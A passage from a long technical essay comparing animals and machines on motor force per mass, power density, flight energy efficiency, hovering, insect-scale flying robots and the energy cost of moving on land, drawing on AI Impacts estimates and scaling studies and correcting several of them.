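The other group consists of motors that work in rapid cycles. The sample included flying birds, bats and insects, swimming fish, running animals, piston engines, electric motors and all types of jets. Their maximum force is proportional to motor mass:

F ≈ 57 × m newtons

The standard deviation is only 14 newtons per kilogram. A cyclic motor can exert a force of about six times its own weight, so an animal or aircraft held up by thrust alone needs motors that make up at least 17% of its mass.

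Under the two laws, a one-kilogram steady motor is about 18 times as strong as a cyclic motor of the same mass, and a one-gram steady motor is about 175 times as strong. Marden (2005), in *Scaling of maximum net force output by motors used for locomotion*, calculates that the two laws give equal force at 4,400 kilograms. Above that mass, cyclic motors also follow the two-thirds law, so their force per kilogram falls as their mass increases. Marden concludes that there is little or no potential for motors larger than those already in use.

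The first law is looser than it looks on a graph spanning more than 25 orders of magnitude in mass. Rospars and Meyer-Vernet collected 329 measurements on about 265 biological motors from some 150 species and divided each force by the motor's cross-section. The typical result was 200 kilopascals, with no significant trend from bacteria to large animals. But individual values run from 3.6 kilopascals for a fruit fly's flight muscle fibres to 1,944 for the pili of one bacterium, the hairs it pulls in to move. The last figure is inflated because it uses the cross-section of the hair and leaves out the motor at its base.

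### Why animals and machines fall on the same lines

Maximum force scales with the two-thirds power of mass because the force that a part can withstand grows with its cross-section, or the square of its length, while its mass grows with the cube. Muscles also follow this rule because their myosin molecules pull side by side, so a whole muscle exerts about the same force per unit area as one molecule. The law gives 3.6 piconewtons for a myosin head with a mass of 130,000 daltons (a dalton is about the mass of a hydrogen atom). Most measurements in Rospars and Meyer-Vernet's list are between 3 and 10 piconewtons.

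Steel motors and protein motors have nearly the same constant, but geometry does not explain why. Hess and colleagues argue that stronger materials are usually denser, with a yield strength (the stress at which a material deforms permanently) roughly proportional to density. For parts of the same mass and shape, a denser material gives a smaller cross-section, which cancels most of its extra strength, so the force a part can withstand grows only with the cube root of density. Steel is about 5.6 times as dense as a hard plastic, so a steel part of the same mass and shape withstands only about 1.8 times the force.

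A plain cube of plastic can withstand about 300 times the force that a motor of the same mass produces. Hess and colleagues attribute this to the few narrow parts that all of a motor's force has to pass through. The crankshaft takes up less than 1% of the engine's cross-section in one Dodge model, and the actin filaments that carry the load in muscle take up less than 3% of the muscle's cross-section.

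Cyclic motors have a different problem because repeated loading cracks and wears out their parts. Engineers commonly estimate that a ball bearing's life in cycles is proportional to (C/P)³, where C is its rated load and P is the actual load. If a motor's capacity grew with the two-thirds power of its mass while its load grew in proportion to its mass, C/P would be inversely proportional to the cube root of mass. A motor a thousand times heavier would then last a thousandth as many cycles. If capacity grew in proportion to mass too, motors of all sizes would last the same number of cycles.

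Marden explains the shared value of 57 by arguing that a motor's life drops very steeply with load at around 50–100 newtons per kilogram. A better material would therefore allow only a slightly higher load, so birds and piston engines have similar limits. Rockets can exceed this limit because they do not have to survive many cycles and their thrust depends on the area of the nozzle. This account fits the data, but Marden and Allen noted in 2002 that no existing theory predicted the common limit, and Hess and Saper say a mechanistic explanation is still missing.

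We know more about how animals get from one law to the other. *A hierarchical analysis of the scaling of force* loaded dragonflies of eight species with lead weights until they could barely take off, and found that maximum lift was proportional to flight muscle mass, at 40 newtons per kilogram. When one flight muscle was isolated and held at a fixed length, its force grew with mass to the power 0.67, as expected. When the muscle was moved back and forth as in flight, the exponent was 0.83. The muscle's lever arm inside the body also grew faster than expected, with mass to the power 0.54, while the lever arm along the wing grew with mass to the power 0.31. Together these give 0.83 + 0.54 − 0.31 = 1.06, close to the exponent of 1 for maximum lift.

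*Beyond power limits* argues that levers may not have to change shape for a muscle's average force over its whole movement to grow faster than its cross-section. This can happen even among animals with identical proportions and muscle properties.

Levers also make the 57 newtons per kilogram hard to apply to a bare electric motor, because a motor produces torque, and the force depends on the distance from the axis. IEEE's *Motors for electric cars and robots* (2024) describes a motor for MIT's four-legged robot Cheetah that weighs 0.86 kilograms and produces 30 newton-metres. This is about 550 newtons per kilogram at the motor's rim and about 70 at the end of a half-metre leg without gears. The stress between the motor's fixed and moving parts is 170 kilopascals, close to the typical 200 for muscle, although the limits are unrelated. Based on the slides' figures for torque and heat, the motor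 would lose about 2.3 kilowatts in its coils at full torque, even while standing still, so it can produce that torque only briefly.

### Could synthetic molecular motors pull much harder?

Hess and colleagues ask whether the line for steady motors is a real ceiling for molecular machines. Energy alone would allow far more force. A molecular motor's force can't exceed the free energy of one cycle divided by the distance the motor moves in that cycle. A strong chemical reaction or a particle of light supplies several hundred zeptojoules (a zeptojoule is 10⁻²¹ joules), and a motor might move a few tenths of a nanometre. At 500 zeptojoules and half a nanometre, the limit is 1,000 piconewtons, over a hundred times the force of myosin.

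Materials might allow it too. Defects make large pieces of material fail well below their theoretical strength, but nanometre-sized structures with strong chemical bonds can have almost no defects. Rotaxanes, synthetic molecules in which a ring slides along a thread, could in theory exert up to 30 piconewtons, while the law gives only 0.2 piconewtons for a molecule of their mass.

The force is hard to use. A motor has to guide its energy into one movement. With so much energy available, the barriers against other movements would be barely higher than the starting energy, and the motor could move in the wrong way or break. Hess and colleagues compare this to early steam engines, which sometimes exploded. Whatever the motor pulls on also has to withstand the force. When researchers fixed a layer of rotaxanes to gold, each pulled with about 10 piconewtons at first and less than half of that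 after 25 cycles, possibly because their attachments to the soft metal failed. Synthetic rotary motors can also contract a centimetre-sized gel by winding up its polymer chains, but the gel ends up close to the ordinary line.

Hess and colleagues doubt that motors could produce more force if they were allowed to wear out quickly, even though halving the load on a simple part such as an axle can make it last a thousand to a million times longer. The body replaces its myosin every other day, after fewer than a million cycles, while a heart muscle works for up to a century, yet both fall on the same line. This doesn't contradict Marden's account of fatigue, which concerns cyclic motors.

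Rotaxanes suggest that single molecules can exceed the line by a large factor, at least briefly, so I would not treat the line as a physical limit. It is still a good guide to what large assemblies of motors achieve today. More force would let robots do without many of their gearboxes, and motors that exert about 100 piconewtons could affect how long chemical bonds last and so reshape ordinary materials.

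### Power per unit mass

Power is force times speed, and motors move their loads at very different speeds. A cyclic motor that exerts 57 newtons per kilogram on something moving at 5 metres per second delivers 285 watts per kilogram. At 250 metres per second, about the speed of an airliner, the same force delivers 14 kilowatts per kilogram. Marden and Allen could therefore find similar forces per kilogram in motors whose power per kilogram varies enormously.

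The power of a muscle per unit mass is σεf/ρ, where σ is its average stress while working, ε is the fraction of its length by which it shortens, f is the number of cycles per second and ρ is its density. The breast muscle of the blue-breasted quail averages 76 kilopascals, shortens by 23% and contracts 23 times per second, which gives about 390 watts per kilogram. Few muscles deliver more. A higher frequency doesn't help much, because the myosin heads have less time to attach and let go. A tree frog's calling muscle contracts 44 times per second but averages only 16 kilopascals and shortens by 8%, so it delivers 54 watts per kilogram. For human muscle, *Effects of Isometric Scaling on Vertical Jumping Performance* assumes a theoretical maximum of 367 watts per kilogram.

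Machines deliver far more power per kilogram than muscle does. The turbine engines of large helicopters deliver about 10 kilowatts per kilogram. In October 2025 the British company YASA announced a 12.7-kilogram electric motor that reaches 750 kilowatts for short periods, or 59 kilowatts per kilogram. This is 150 times the quail's figure, so muscle reaches at most 1/150 of the physical limit on this measure and is not a ceiling for machines.

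Single protein motors are much closer to the machines in power per kilogram. If an ATP synthase makes 300 ATP molecules per second, it delivers 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ watts. Its two main parts weigh about 560,000 daltons in bacteria, which gives roughly 27 kilowatts per kilogram. Muscle delivers much less, partly because its mass also includes filaments, calcium pumps, water and mitochondria. Heat often limits the power of large motors, but a single molecule loses heat to the surrounding water almost instantly. Hess and Saper suggest that single molecular motors may instead be limited by how fast fuel can reach them.

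The 150-fold gap also depends on what counts as the motor. YASA's motor needs a battery, and a fast electric car's battery pack delivers around one kilowatt per kilogram. A pack supplying 750 kilowatts would weigh about 750 kilograms, which lowers the whole system's power density to about one kilowatt per kilogram, or 2.5 times that of the quail's muscle. If the flight lasts more than a few seconds, the quail's heart and lungs should count too.

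## Flight

Muscle delivers far less power per kilogram than a jet engine or a good electric motor, yet some birds cross oceans on very little food. A flyer's range on a given amount of energy depends on its wings and body as well as its motor.

### The energy of level flight

In steady level flight, lift equals the flyer's weight, mg, and thrust equals drag. The lift-to-drag ratio L/D is lift divided by drag, so drag is mg/(L/D), and moving a distance d against it takes work equal to mgd/(L/D). The flyer turns only a fraction η of its energy supply into this work. The energy E for the trip is therefore:

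E = mgd / (η × L/D)

Rearranging gives two measures of efficiency, one with the mass and one without:

mass × distance per energy = η × (L/D) / g

distance per energy = η × (L/D) / (mg)

Drag itself has two parts. Friction and air pressure on the body grow with the square of speed. The other part comes from making lift, because wings hold a flyer up by pushing air down, and a slow flyer meets less air and has to push it down harder. A derivation published by Life Itself adds the two parts:

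D = ½cρAv² + ½(mg)² / (ρv²A_s)

Here v is speed, ρ is air density, A is frontal area and c is the drag coefficient. A_s is the cross-section of the air that the wings push down, which for an ideal wing is a circle as wide as the wingspan. The first term grows with speed and the second shrinks, so drag is lowest at the speed where they are equal. At that speed L/D = √(A_s/(cA)), which depends on neither weight nor air density.

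A flyer goes far on little energy if it has a wide wingspan and a small, smooth body. Physics sets no single maximum for the lift-to-drag ratio (L/D), since an engineer can keep lengthening the wings until they bend too much or break. A physical limit for flight only makes sense for a stated size, speed and material.

### Two animals and ten machines

AI Impacts used both measures. Ronny Fernandez, who did most of the research, began with the Boeing 747, the wandering albatross and the monarch butterfly, and then looked for machines built to save fuel. These included the *Gossamer Albatross*, a human-powered aircraft that crossed the English Channel, and the *Spirit of Butt's Farm*, a model aeroplane that crossed the Atlantic on a gallon of fuel. The group added the solar-powered Zephyr in 2022. The table gives the middle estimates and the value of η × L/D that each implies.

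| Flyer | Mass × distance per energy (kg·m/J) | Implied η × L/D | Distance per energy (m/kJ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monarch butterfly | 0.21 | 2.1 | 350,000 |
| Wandering albatross | 2.2 | 22 | 240 |
| Airbus Zephyr S | 111.7 | 1,100 | 1,490 |
| Spirit of Butt's Farm | 0.12 | 1.2 | 32 |
| Gossamer Albatross | 0.32 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Paramotor | 0.079 | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| Wright Model B | 0.078 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
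| Wright Flyer | 0.042 | 0.4 | 0.13 |
| P-51 Mustang | 0.38 | 3.7 | 0.083 |
| Vickers Vimy | 0.17 | 1.7 | 0.038 |
| Airbus A320 | 0.47 | 4.6 | 0.0078 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.61 | 6.0 | 0.0021 |

The Zephyr scores 50 times higher than the albatross on the first measure, but the monarch scores about 200 times higher than the Zephyr on the second, distance per energy. Distance per energy has an extra factor of 1/m, and a 75-kilogram Zephyr weighs as much as 125,000 monarchs, so the monarch does better despite its poor η × L/D. An engineer trying to maximize distance per energy would build the smallest machine that can fly in a straight line. AI Impacts wanted to include tiny drones for this reason but found no data on them.

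### Checking the table

The implied values of η × L/D make it easy to spot mistakes. *Energy efficiency of Boeing 747-400* (Fernandez, 2020) uses 10.77 kilograms of fuel per kilometre and a mass somewhere between empty and fully loaded, which gives a product between 3.8 and 8. Jet engines turn about a third of their fuel's energy into useful work (η) and a 747 has an L/D of about 17, so we would expect a little under 6.

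The albatross has an L/D of about 21, and muscle turns about a quarter of food energy into work, so the product of the two should be around 5. The table implies 22, which would require muscles that waste no energy. *Energy efficiency of wandering albatross flight* (Fernandez, 2020) uses an average ground speed of 12 metres per second and a power consumption of about 50 watts, 2.35 times the resting rate. Subtracting the resting rate leaves 29 watts for flying, enough for about 7 watts of mechanical work. An 8.5-kilogram albatross moving at 12 metres per second through still air would need about 48 watts of mechanical work, so the wind must supply most of the difference.

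Albatrosses get this energy mainly by dynamic soaring. Wind is slower near the sea than higher up, so a bird that climbs into the wind meets faster air as it rises, which keeps its airspeed up. It then turns and dives with the wind behind it. *Experimental verification of dynamic soaring* lists other possible sources, including rising air over waves and the sheltered air behind their crests. AI Impacts states that its scores leave out energy from wind and sunlight.

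AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of Airbus Zephyr S* (2022) leaves out most of the energy the Zephyr used. It divides a flight of 56,000 kilometres by the energy in one full battery, 24 kilograms of cells at 435 watt-hours per kilogram. But the aircraft recharged its battery from the sun every day, and the flight lasted 64 days according to the U.S. Army's *APNT/Space CFT concludes high altitude experimentation* (2022), so the calculation counts about one sixty-fourth of the energy. AI Impacts gives the length of the flight as 26 days, which the Army article reports as roughly the previous record.

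The aircraft's power gives a better estimate. *Energy as the Fourth NTN Service* (Ahmad and Alouini, 2026) describes an aircraft of this type that weighs 65 kilograms and uses 400–500 watts. At 450 watts, the 1,500 hours that the Army reports would take 2,430 megajoules. This gives 23 metres per kilojoule and, for a mass of 65 to 75 kilograms, 1.5–1.7 kg·m/J. This implies an η × L/D of 15–17, which is plausible for an efficient motor and long wings. The estimate is rough, because some of the power runs the payload and wind affects the distance. If we count the sunlight that falls on the solar cells instead of the electricity they produce, the score falls to about 0.4 kg·m/J.

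The monarch's score depends on how much it soars. AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of monarch butterfly flight* (2020) assumes that soaring takes about as much energy as resting. Its high estimate has the butterfly soaring 85% of the time, as two observers saw on an especially good day, and its low estimate has it soaring half the time. According to the University of Toronto Mississauga's *Tactics and Vectors 98/99*, Alan Masters and colleagues calculated that flapping uses 28–31 times as much energy as soaring, although they also assumed that soaring takes no more energy than rest. Under its own power alone, a monarch flies 99–143 metres per joule, or 0.06–0.09 kg·m/J. At a muscle efficiency of about 20%, this implies an L/D of 3–4.

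These corrections remove most of the differences in mass × distance per energy. Under its own power, an albatross would reach about 0.5 kg·m/J, compared with 0.6 for the 747 and 1.5–1.7 for the Zephyr. Including the losses from generating electricity reduces the Zephyr's advantage further. The group's original conclusion that evolution was ahead by a factor of 1.7 to 7.7 no longer holds either, because it left out the energy the albatross gets from the wind.

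The monarch's lead in distance per unit of energy gets larger. With the Zephyr at 23 metres per kilojoule, the best machine in the table is the Spirit of Butt's Farm at 32. A monarch flying under its own power travels 3,000 to 4,500 times as far per kilojoule, and almost all of that advantage comes from its low weight.

### Gliding

Lift-to-drag ratios allow a cleaner comparison because they exclude the motor and the energy supply. The wandering albatross has the highest ratio of any bird, about 21, and common terns reach about half that. Airliners reach 17–20, although they are designed to fly close to the speed of sound, where drag rises steeply, rather than to maximize this ratio.

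The best gliders do much better. A comment in the Physics Forums thread *Wing Span Efficiency Factor* (2013) gives a ratio of about 60 at over 60 knots for the Nimbus 4T, a glider with a wingspan of more than 80 feet. This is a weak source, but the figure is consistent with the known performance of high-end gliders. The albatross therefore reaches at most about a third of the physical limit if engineers can choose the size and materials.

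Natural selection was likely to leave this gap, because birds also use their wings for things other than gliding. Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *New Research Unlocks Clues About the Iconic Flight of the Wandering Albatross* reports that tracked albatrosses fly much more slowly than theory allows. The researchers suspect that the birds do this to keep the forces on their wings tolerable, because bone and muscle are weaker than aluminium and titanium.

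Suppose a motor glider has an L/D of 60 and its motor and propeller together are 80% efficient. Its η × L/D is 48, which gives a score of 4.9 kg·m/J of electricity. If the electricity comes from a gas power plant that is 64% efficient, the glider's score is about 3 kg·m/J of fuel, six times the albatross's score without wind. Real motor gliders would do somewhat worse because the motor and propeller add weight and drag.

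### Speed, payload, altitude and endurance

People want more from a flyer than energy efficiency, and machines are far ahead of animals on several other measures, though not all.

| Measure | Animal | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Speed in level flight | Common swift, about 110 km/h | SR-71 jet, 3,530 km/h (1976) |
| Payload | Large eagles, several kilograms | Antonov An-225, 254 tonnes (2001) |
| Altitude | Rüppell's vulture, 11,300 m (1973) | Helios solar aircraft, 29,500 m (2001) |
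| Time without landing | Common swift, about 10 months | Zephyr, 67 days (2025) |

To fly at speed v, a flyer needs gv/(L/D) watts of useful power per kilogram of its total mass. An airliner at 250 metres per second with an L/D of 17 needs 144 watts per kilogram. Stanford Engineering's *Hummingbirds vs. helicopters* puts the typical output of vertebrate muscle at roughly 100 watts per kilogram, so a bird that is one-fifth flight muscle has about 20 watts per kilogram of body. With an L/D of 10, that allows about 20 metres per second, and many birds fly at around this speed. Changing a bird's wings could not bring it near the speed of an airliner.

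Aircraft can carry more than birds mostly because they are larger. A fully loaded 747 carries 213 tonnes of fuel, passengers and cargo, which is 1.16 times its empty weight. A harpy eagle can lift more than three-quarters of its own weight.

Flight takes more power at altitude because the speed of lowest drag rises as the air gets thinner. At 20 kilometres, air is about a fourteenth as dense as at sea level, so the same aircraft has to fly 3.7 times as fast and use 3.7 times as much power. A bird would also need more oxygen where less is available. Piloted solar aircraft still fly well below the altitude reached by the uncrewed Helios. Their record is 9,640 metres, set in 2025 by a pilot who also used rising warm air (eNCA, *Swiss solar-powered plane altitude record confirmed*, 2026).

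Endurance is the only record in the table that an animal still holds. The Zephyr, built by the Airbus subsidiary AALTO, flew for 67 days, 6 hours and 52 minutes in a flight that ended on 28 April 2025, according to AALTO's *Zephyr sets world record for longest continuous flight*. Swifts eat insects in flight and the Zephyr recharges from the sun, so neither has to land for energy.

The need to store energy for the night limits solar aircraft. Ahmad and Alouini calculate that a 65-kilogram aircraft needs 5–6 kilowatt-hours for a 12-hour night, which takes about 15 kilograms of battery and leaves about 5 kilograms for the payload. A bigger battery needs bigger wings and a stronger frame, which need more battery. Winter nights at 45–60° latitude last more than 14 hours, so these aircraft can stay up all year only within about 40° of the equator.

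Other solar aircraft have not stayed up nearly as long as the Zephyr. A Skydweller drone flew for 192 hours and 14 minutes before a storm brought it down in the Gulf of Mexico (Werner, 2026, *Heroic Final Flight Of The Skydweller Drone Lasted Eight Days*). In November 2026 the ApusNeo, which has an 18-metre wingspan, had flown for 80 hours and was aiming for 100 (Kardoudi, 2026, *Solar plane soars to 47,600 ft, on target to fly 100 hours*). ETH Zurich's AtlantikSolar had flown for 81 hours by 2017, then the record for aircraft under 50 kilograms (*High-Fidelity Solar Power Income Modeling for Solar-Electric UAVs*, 2017).

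### Why small size changes the contest

Small wings generally have more friction for their area and speed than large ones because they operate at lower Reynolds numbers. The Reynolds number, Re = vl/ν, measures the air's inertia relative to its viscosity, where v is the airspeed, l is the width of the wing from front to back and ν is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ square metres per second near the ground. It is tens of millions for an airliner's wing, around 200,000 for an albatross's and around 1,000 for a honeybee's. When air flows smoothly over a flat plate, the friction coefficient is about 1.33/√Re, so a bee's wing has roughly 14 times as much friction as an albatross's for its area and speed. A bee-sized glider therefore could not come close to a lift-to-drag ratio of 60.

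Lift also gets harder to produce at smaller sizes. It is proportional to wing area times the square of wing speed, so a flapping wing of length l that beats f times per second produces lift proportional to f²l⁴. Weight grows with l³, so lift per unit of weight is proportional to f²l. An insect half as long must therefore beat its wings 1.4 times as fast or have relatively larger wings. *Adaptations in wing morphology rather than wingbeat kinematics enable flight* reports that smaller hoverfly species rely on changes in their wings.

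Insects and hummingbirds also hold their wings at steep angles that would make an aeroplane's wing stall. As the wing sweeps forward, a small, stable vortex forms along its front edge, and the low pressure inside it adds lift. The steep angle also increases drag. *Active and passive stabilization of body pitch in insect flight* lists a lift coefficient of 1.8 and a drag coefficient of 2.3 for honeybee wings, giving an L/D of only about 0.8. That is poor by an airliner's standards, but such a wing can still be a good way to support a bee's weight.

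Ordinary electric motors also produce less power per kilogram and suffer more friction at the scale of millimetres, which makes them unsuitable for robots under a gram, according to *Design, Characterization, and Liftoff of an Insect-Scale Soft Robotic Dragonfly*. Batteries are a further problem because they store little energy for their weight. If a fraction b of a flyer's mass is fuel or battery that holds u joules per kilogram, its range is about b × u × η × (L/D)/g, where η is its efficiency and L/D is its lift-to-drag ratio. Size affects range only through η, L/D and the quality of the battery, all of which get worse in tiny machines.

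Fat holds about 38 megajoules per kilogram, compared with 1.6 for the Zephyr's cells and about 0.4 for the battery in one recent insect-sized robot. A monarch with 140 milligrams of fat could flap vigorously for 11 hours and cover about 530 kilometres. At its slower cruising speed, it would use less energy per metre and could cover about 760 kilometres in 42 hours. Its migration can be 3,000 kilometres long, so it also has to soar or feed on the way. Even so, a researcher quoted in the University of Alabama in Huntsville's *Undulating flight saves Monarchs energy, says award-winning study with drone implications* says state-of-the-art drones can't match that range.

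### Hummingbirds and small rotors

A hovering flyer covers no distance, so the useful measure is how much power it needs to hold up its weight. The physical minimum comes from the air it pushes down. If the wings or rotors sweep an area A and push air through it at speed v, the air ends up moving at 2v, and the upward force is 2ρAv². Setting this equal to the weight W gives the minimum power:

P = Wv = W × √(W / (2ρA))

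Large, light wings need less power, which is why helicopters have long blades. Real wings need more than the theoretical minimum power because of friction and drag.

At the size of a hummingbird, birds and machines perform almost equally well. Kruyt, Quicazán-Rubio and colleagues (2014), in *Hummingbird wing efficacy depends on aspect ratio and compares with helicopter rotors*, spun 26 wings from 12 kinds of hummingbird at realistic speeds and angles, and measured their lift and the power needed to produce it. The wings performed much like the rotor of an advanced micro-helicopter. Co-author David Lentink told Live Science that the best micro-helicopter matches the average hummingbird. The best hummingbirds still did better, and Lentink thought the rotor's power use could improve by up to 27% (RedOrbit's *Hummingbird Wings Generate Lift More Efficiently Than The Best Micro-Helicopter Blades*).

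The steep angles help explain why the birds do so well. A follow-up with model wings found that long, slender blades like a helicopter's are extremely efficient at shallow angles but stall at the angles hummingbirds use. At those angles, wings with hummingbird proportions needed about 20% less power (Stanford, 2015). Both experiments spun the wings steadily in one direction, so they compare wing shapes but leave out the energy needed to reverse a wing at the end of every stroke.

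Hummingbirds' lifting ability is not a ceiling for machines, however. *Outperforming hummingbirds' load-lifting capability with a lightweight hummingbird-like flapping-wing mechanism* describes a machine that lifts more than the birds can while beating its wings 40 times per second, compared with 56 for a rufous hummingbird carrying its maximum load. Larger machines can also hover for hours. In 2026 Luke Maximo Bell's team kept a battery-powered multirotor in the air for 4 hours, 21 minutes and 39 seconds, over an hour longer than the previous official record from July 2025 (sUAS News' *Smashing SiFly's time* (2026)).

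### Robots the size of insects

Until recently, most flying robots weighing less than a gram trailed a power wire or needed a laser, radio waves or very bright lights aimed at them, and untethered ones could fly for only a second or so. *An untethered sub-gram flapping-wing flight system* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) describes a 984-milligram robot that flew for more than 240 seconds on its own battery and climbed above 10 metres. Its wings beat 88 times per second, driven by piezoelectric ceramics, which bend when a voltage is applied. Two pairs of actuators vibrate like the prongs of a tuning fork, so their shaking cancels out in the body and more of the energy goes into the wings.

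The robot draws about 400 milliwatts to produce 1,250 milligrams of lift. The hovering formula gives a minimum of 14 milliwatts for wings that sweep a circle 6.8 centimetres across, so the robot is under 4% efficient. The circuit that raises the battery's voltage wastes more than half the power before it reaches the wings. Lu and colleagues report that an earlier battery-powered robot from Toyota, which flew for less than a second, produced nearly twice as much lift per watt.

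Insects may not be far ahead of robots on power. The monarch estimates are based on an assumed 0.23 watts per gram for vigorous flapping flight, a figure measured in another butterfly species. Lu's robot uses 0.41 watts per gram, and Toyota's would need about 0.17 per gram of lift. The comparison slightly favors the robots, because the butterfly's figure covers everything its body does and its metabolism still has to process the energy in food, while a battery supplies electricity directly.

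The gap in endurance is much larger. A monarch can flap for 11 hours, about 165 times as long as Lu's robot can fly. The robot's battery makes up 36% of its mass, yet the butterfly's fat holds 40 times as much energy. The butterfly also uses about a third as much power, and the robot can't use its battery's full charge. Better wings alone would therefore close little of the gap.

Control is the other big difference. Small bodies turn and tip quickly, and a gust or the pull of a power wire can destabilize them. Lu's robot measures and controls its own height, but it stays upright mainly because of a long arm that resists tipping. A person sends it commands by Bluetooth. Other robots fly much more skilfully, but on a tether. *Aerobatic maneuvers in insect-scale flapping-wing aerial robots* (2025) describes a 750-milligram robot that performs insect-like acrobatics. *Model-Reference Adaptive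 Flight Control of a 95-mg Insect-Scale Flapping-Wing Aerial Robot* (2026) describes a robot about the weight of a honeybee that can control its position and orientation in every direction.

*Controlled Flight of an Insect-Scale Flapping-Wing Robot* (Hsiao, Kieu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1.29-gram robot that carries its own sensors and computer. It held its position to within about 4 centimetres, and in a 30-second flight it avoided obstacles and landed on a sunflower while a person steered with a joystick. Its artificial muscles used 2.04 watts to hover, about four times as much per gram as Lu's robot, and drew that power from an external source. The sensors and computer used only 0.12 watts, so in this design the muscles' power use and the lack of an onboard battery are much bigger obstacles than the computing. A fruit fly also navigates and finds its own food, with about 140,000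 neurons.

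## Moving on land

Flying animals and machines have to use energy to stay up. On land the ground supports the traveller's weight, so moving from place to place could in principle take almost no energy. Trains come close to this, but legged animals and robots do not.

### The energy cost of a kilometre

The cost of transport is the energy a traveller uses, divided by its weight times the distance it covers. It has no units:

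cost of transport = E / (mgd) = P / (mgv)

The second form of the cost of transport uses power P and speed v. For a flyer, it equals 1/(η × L/D), so the Boeing 747, with an η × L/D of 6.0, has a cost of transport of 0.17.

A person walking at a comfortable pace uses about 3.35 joules per kilogram per metre, so a 70-kilogram person uses 234 kilojoules to walk a kilometre. Dividing that energy by the person's weight (687 newtons) times the distance (1,000 metres) gives a cost of transport of 0.34.

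Large animals use less energy per kilogram than small ones to run the same distance, partly because short legs have to take many quick steps. In 1982 the physiologist Richard Taylor and colleagues fitted a formula to measurements of running birds and mammals. It gives the energy for each additional metre as 10.7 × m^(−0.316) joules per kilogram, where m is body mass in kilograms.

A cyclist has the same muscles as a walker, so cycling shows how much energy wheels alone can save. A 75-kilogram rider on a 10-kilogram bicycle needs about 60 watts at the wheels to travel at 5 metres per second. Muscles that are 25% efficient use about 235 watts of food energy to supply this, and the body's resting metabolism uses about 80 more. The cost of transport is 315 / (85 × 9.81 × 5), or about 0.08, which is less than a quarter of the walker's.

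Legged robots can also be energy-efficient. *RAIBO2* reports that a four-legged Korean robot has a cost of transport (energy used per unit of weight and distance) of 0.25, compared with 0.37 for a human runner.

| Traveller | Energy counted | Cost of transport |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse running (20 g) | Food | 3.8 |
| Dog running (30 kg) | Food | 0.37 |
| Person running | Food | 0.37 |
| Person walking | Food | 0.34 |
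| RAIBO2 robot | Electricity | 0.25 |
| Horse running (500 kg) | Food | 0.15 |
| Petrol car | Fuel | 0.13 |
| Elephant (4 tonnes) | Food | 0.08 |
| Cyclist | Food | 0.08 |
| Electric car | Electricity | 0.03 |
| Diesel freight train | Fuel | 0.01 |

The mouse, dog, horse and elephant figures come from Taylor's formula, which leaves out the energy an animal uses while standing still. The car figures assume that a 1,500-kilogram petrol car uses 6 litres per 100 kilometres and that an 1,800-kilogram electric car uses 15 kilowatt-hours over the same distance. The train carries a ton of cargo 480 miles on a gallon of diesel, and the cargo makes up half the train's total weight.

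If the electricity comes from a gas power plant that is 64% efficient, RAIBO2's energy use per unit of weight and distance rises to 0.39 and its advantage over the human runner disappears. The train's advantage is too large for this correction to matter. There is no fixed physical minimum, because a body moving at a constant speed on level ground needs energy only to overcome friction and air resistance. Animals therefore don't set a ceiling for machines on this measure, and even an elephant uses about eight times as much energy as a train for the same weight and distance.

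### Wheels and legs

To see why rolling is cheap, imagine a wheel without a rim that walks on the tips of its spokes. Each time a spoke lands, the hub has to change direction by θ, the angle between neighbouring spokes. The impact wastes the part of the motion that points along the new spoke:

energy lost per kilogram per step = ½v² sin²θ

A rimless wheel with eight spokes, each 0.9 metres long, takes steps of 0.69 metres, much like a person's. At 1.4 metres per second it loses 0.71 joules per kilogram per metre, a cost of transport of 0.07. Replacing that energy with muscles would take about 0.29 in food energy, close to the 0.34 measured in people. The match is partly luck, because people reduce the loss by pushing off with the back foot before the front foot lands, but also spend energy swinging their legs. With 100 spokes, the wheel's cost of transport drops to 0.007, and with a complete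 rim it drops to zero.

A legged robot's motors also use energy when they are only holding the body up. About two-thirds of a walking robot's energy turns into heat in the motors and their electronics, according to Krywko's *Watch a robot dog run a marathon faster than the average human*. The rest goes into gear friction, slipping feet and the jolt of each step. RAIBO2's team therefore made the legs lighter, chose motors that need less current for the same torque, and trained the software to set the feet down softly.

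Real wheels still lose energy because the wheel and the ground deform. Rolling resistance is about 0.001–0.002 of the weight for steel wheels on rails, 0.01 for car tyres on asphalt and 0.2–0.3 for tyres in loose sand. With an engine that is 25% efficient, driving through sand takes about 1 joule of fuel energy per newton of weight per metre, three times as much as walking on firm ground.

Steps are even worse for a wheel. Pulling a wheel of radius r and load W over a step of height h takes a horizontal force of W√(2rh − h²)/(r − h). For a wheel with a radius of 35 centimetres and a 10-centimetre step, which a person would step over, this is 98% of the load.

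Wheels are therefore efficient only on roads and railways, and the cost of transport excludes the energy used to build that infrastructure. Where roads were poor, pack animals could outcompete wheeled vehicles even in commerce. The historian Richard Bulliet has described how pack camels replaced carts across much of the Middle East from late Roman times.

This also helps explain why no large animal has wheels. Nerves and blood vessels can't easily cross a joint that turns freely, but even a working wheel would have been little use on most natural ground. The biologist Richard Dawkins has argued that selection would not favor road-building, because an animal that cleared a road would also help competitors that had done none of the work. Rolling itself is not the problem, since a few spiders and caterpillars roll to escape predators.

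### Why robots lost to animals in 2024

On natural ground, animals are most fairly compared with legged machines. *Why animals can outrun robots* (Burden, Libby and colleagues, 2024) found that animals outperformed robots in range, agility and robustness.

Range is how far a runner can go without help in a given environment. The Cornell robot Ranger made the longest walk by a legged robot on one charge, covering 65 kilometres in 31 hours. For its weight, Ranger used half as much energy as a walking person, but it needed a smooth track, and a small stone could have tripped it. Exceptional human athletes can run hundreds of kilometres over several days if they eat on the way.

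Agility includes speed, jumping and turning. Some robots came close to the speed of animals their size on flat ground, but animals were faster at every size, and their lead grew on loose or uneven surfaces. Robustness is how well a runner keeps its range and agility when its body or surroundings change. A rhinoceros beetle can carry 30 times its own weight, and many insects shed a leg to escape a predator, but heavy loads or damaged legs ruined robots' performance.

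The team then asked whether animals have better parts. They divided a runner into five subsystems: power, frame, actuation (muscles or motors), sensing and control. The table gives the main results from *Supplementary Materials for Why animals can outrun robots* (Burden, 2024).

| Subsystem | Measure | Animals | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Stored energy, kWh/kg | 6.7 (fat) | 2.7 (petrol), 0.2 (battery) |
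| Power | Delivered power, kW/kg | 1.2 | 0.2 (petrol), 10.9 (battery) |
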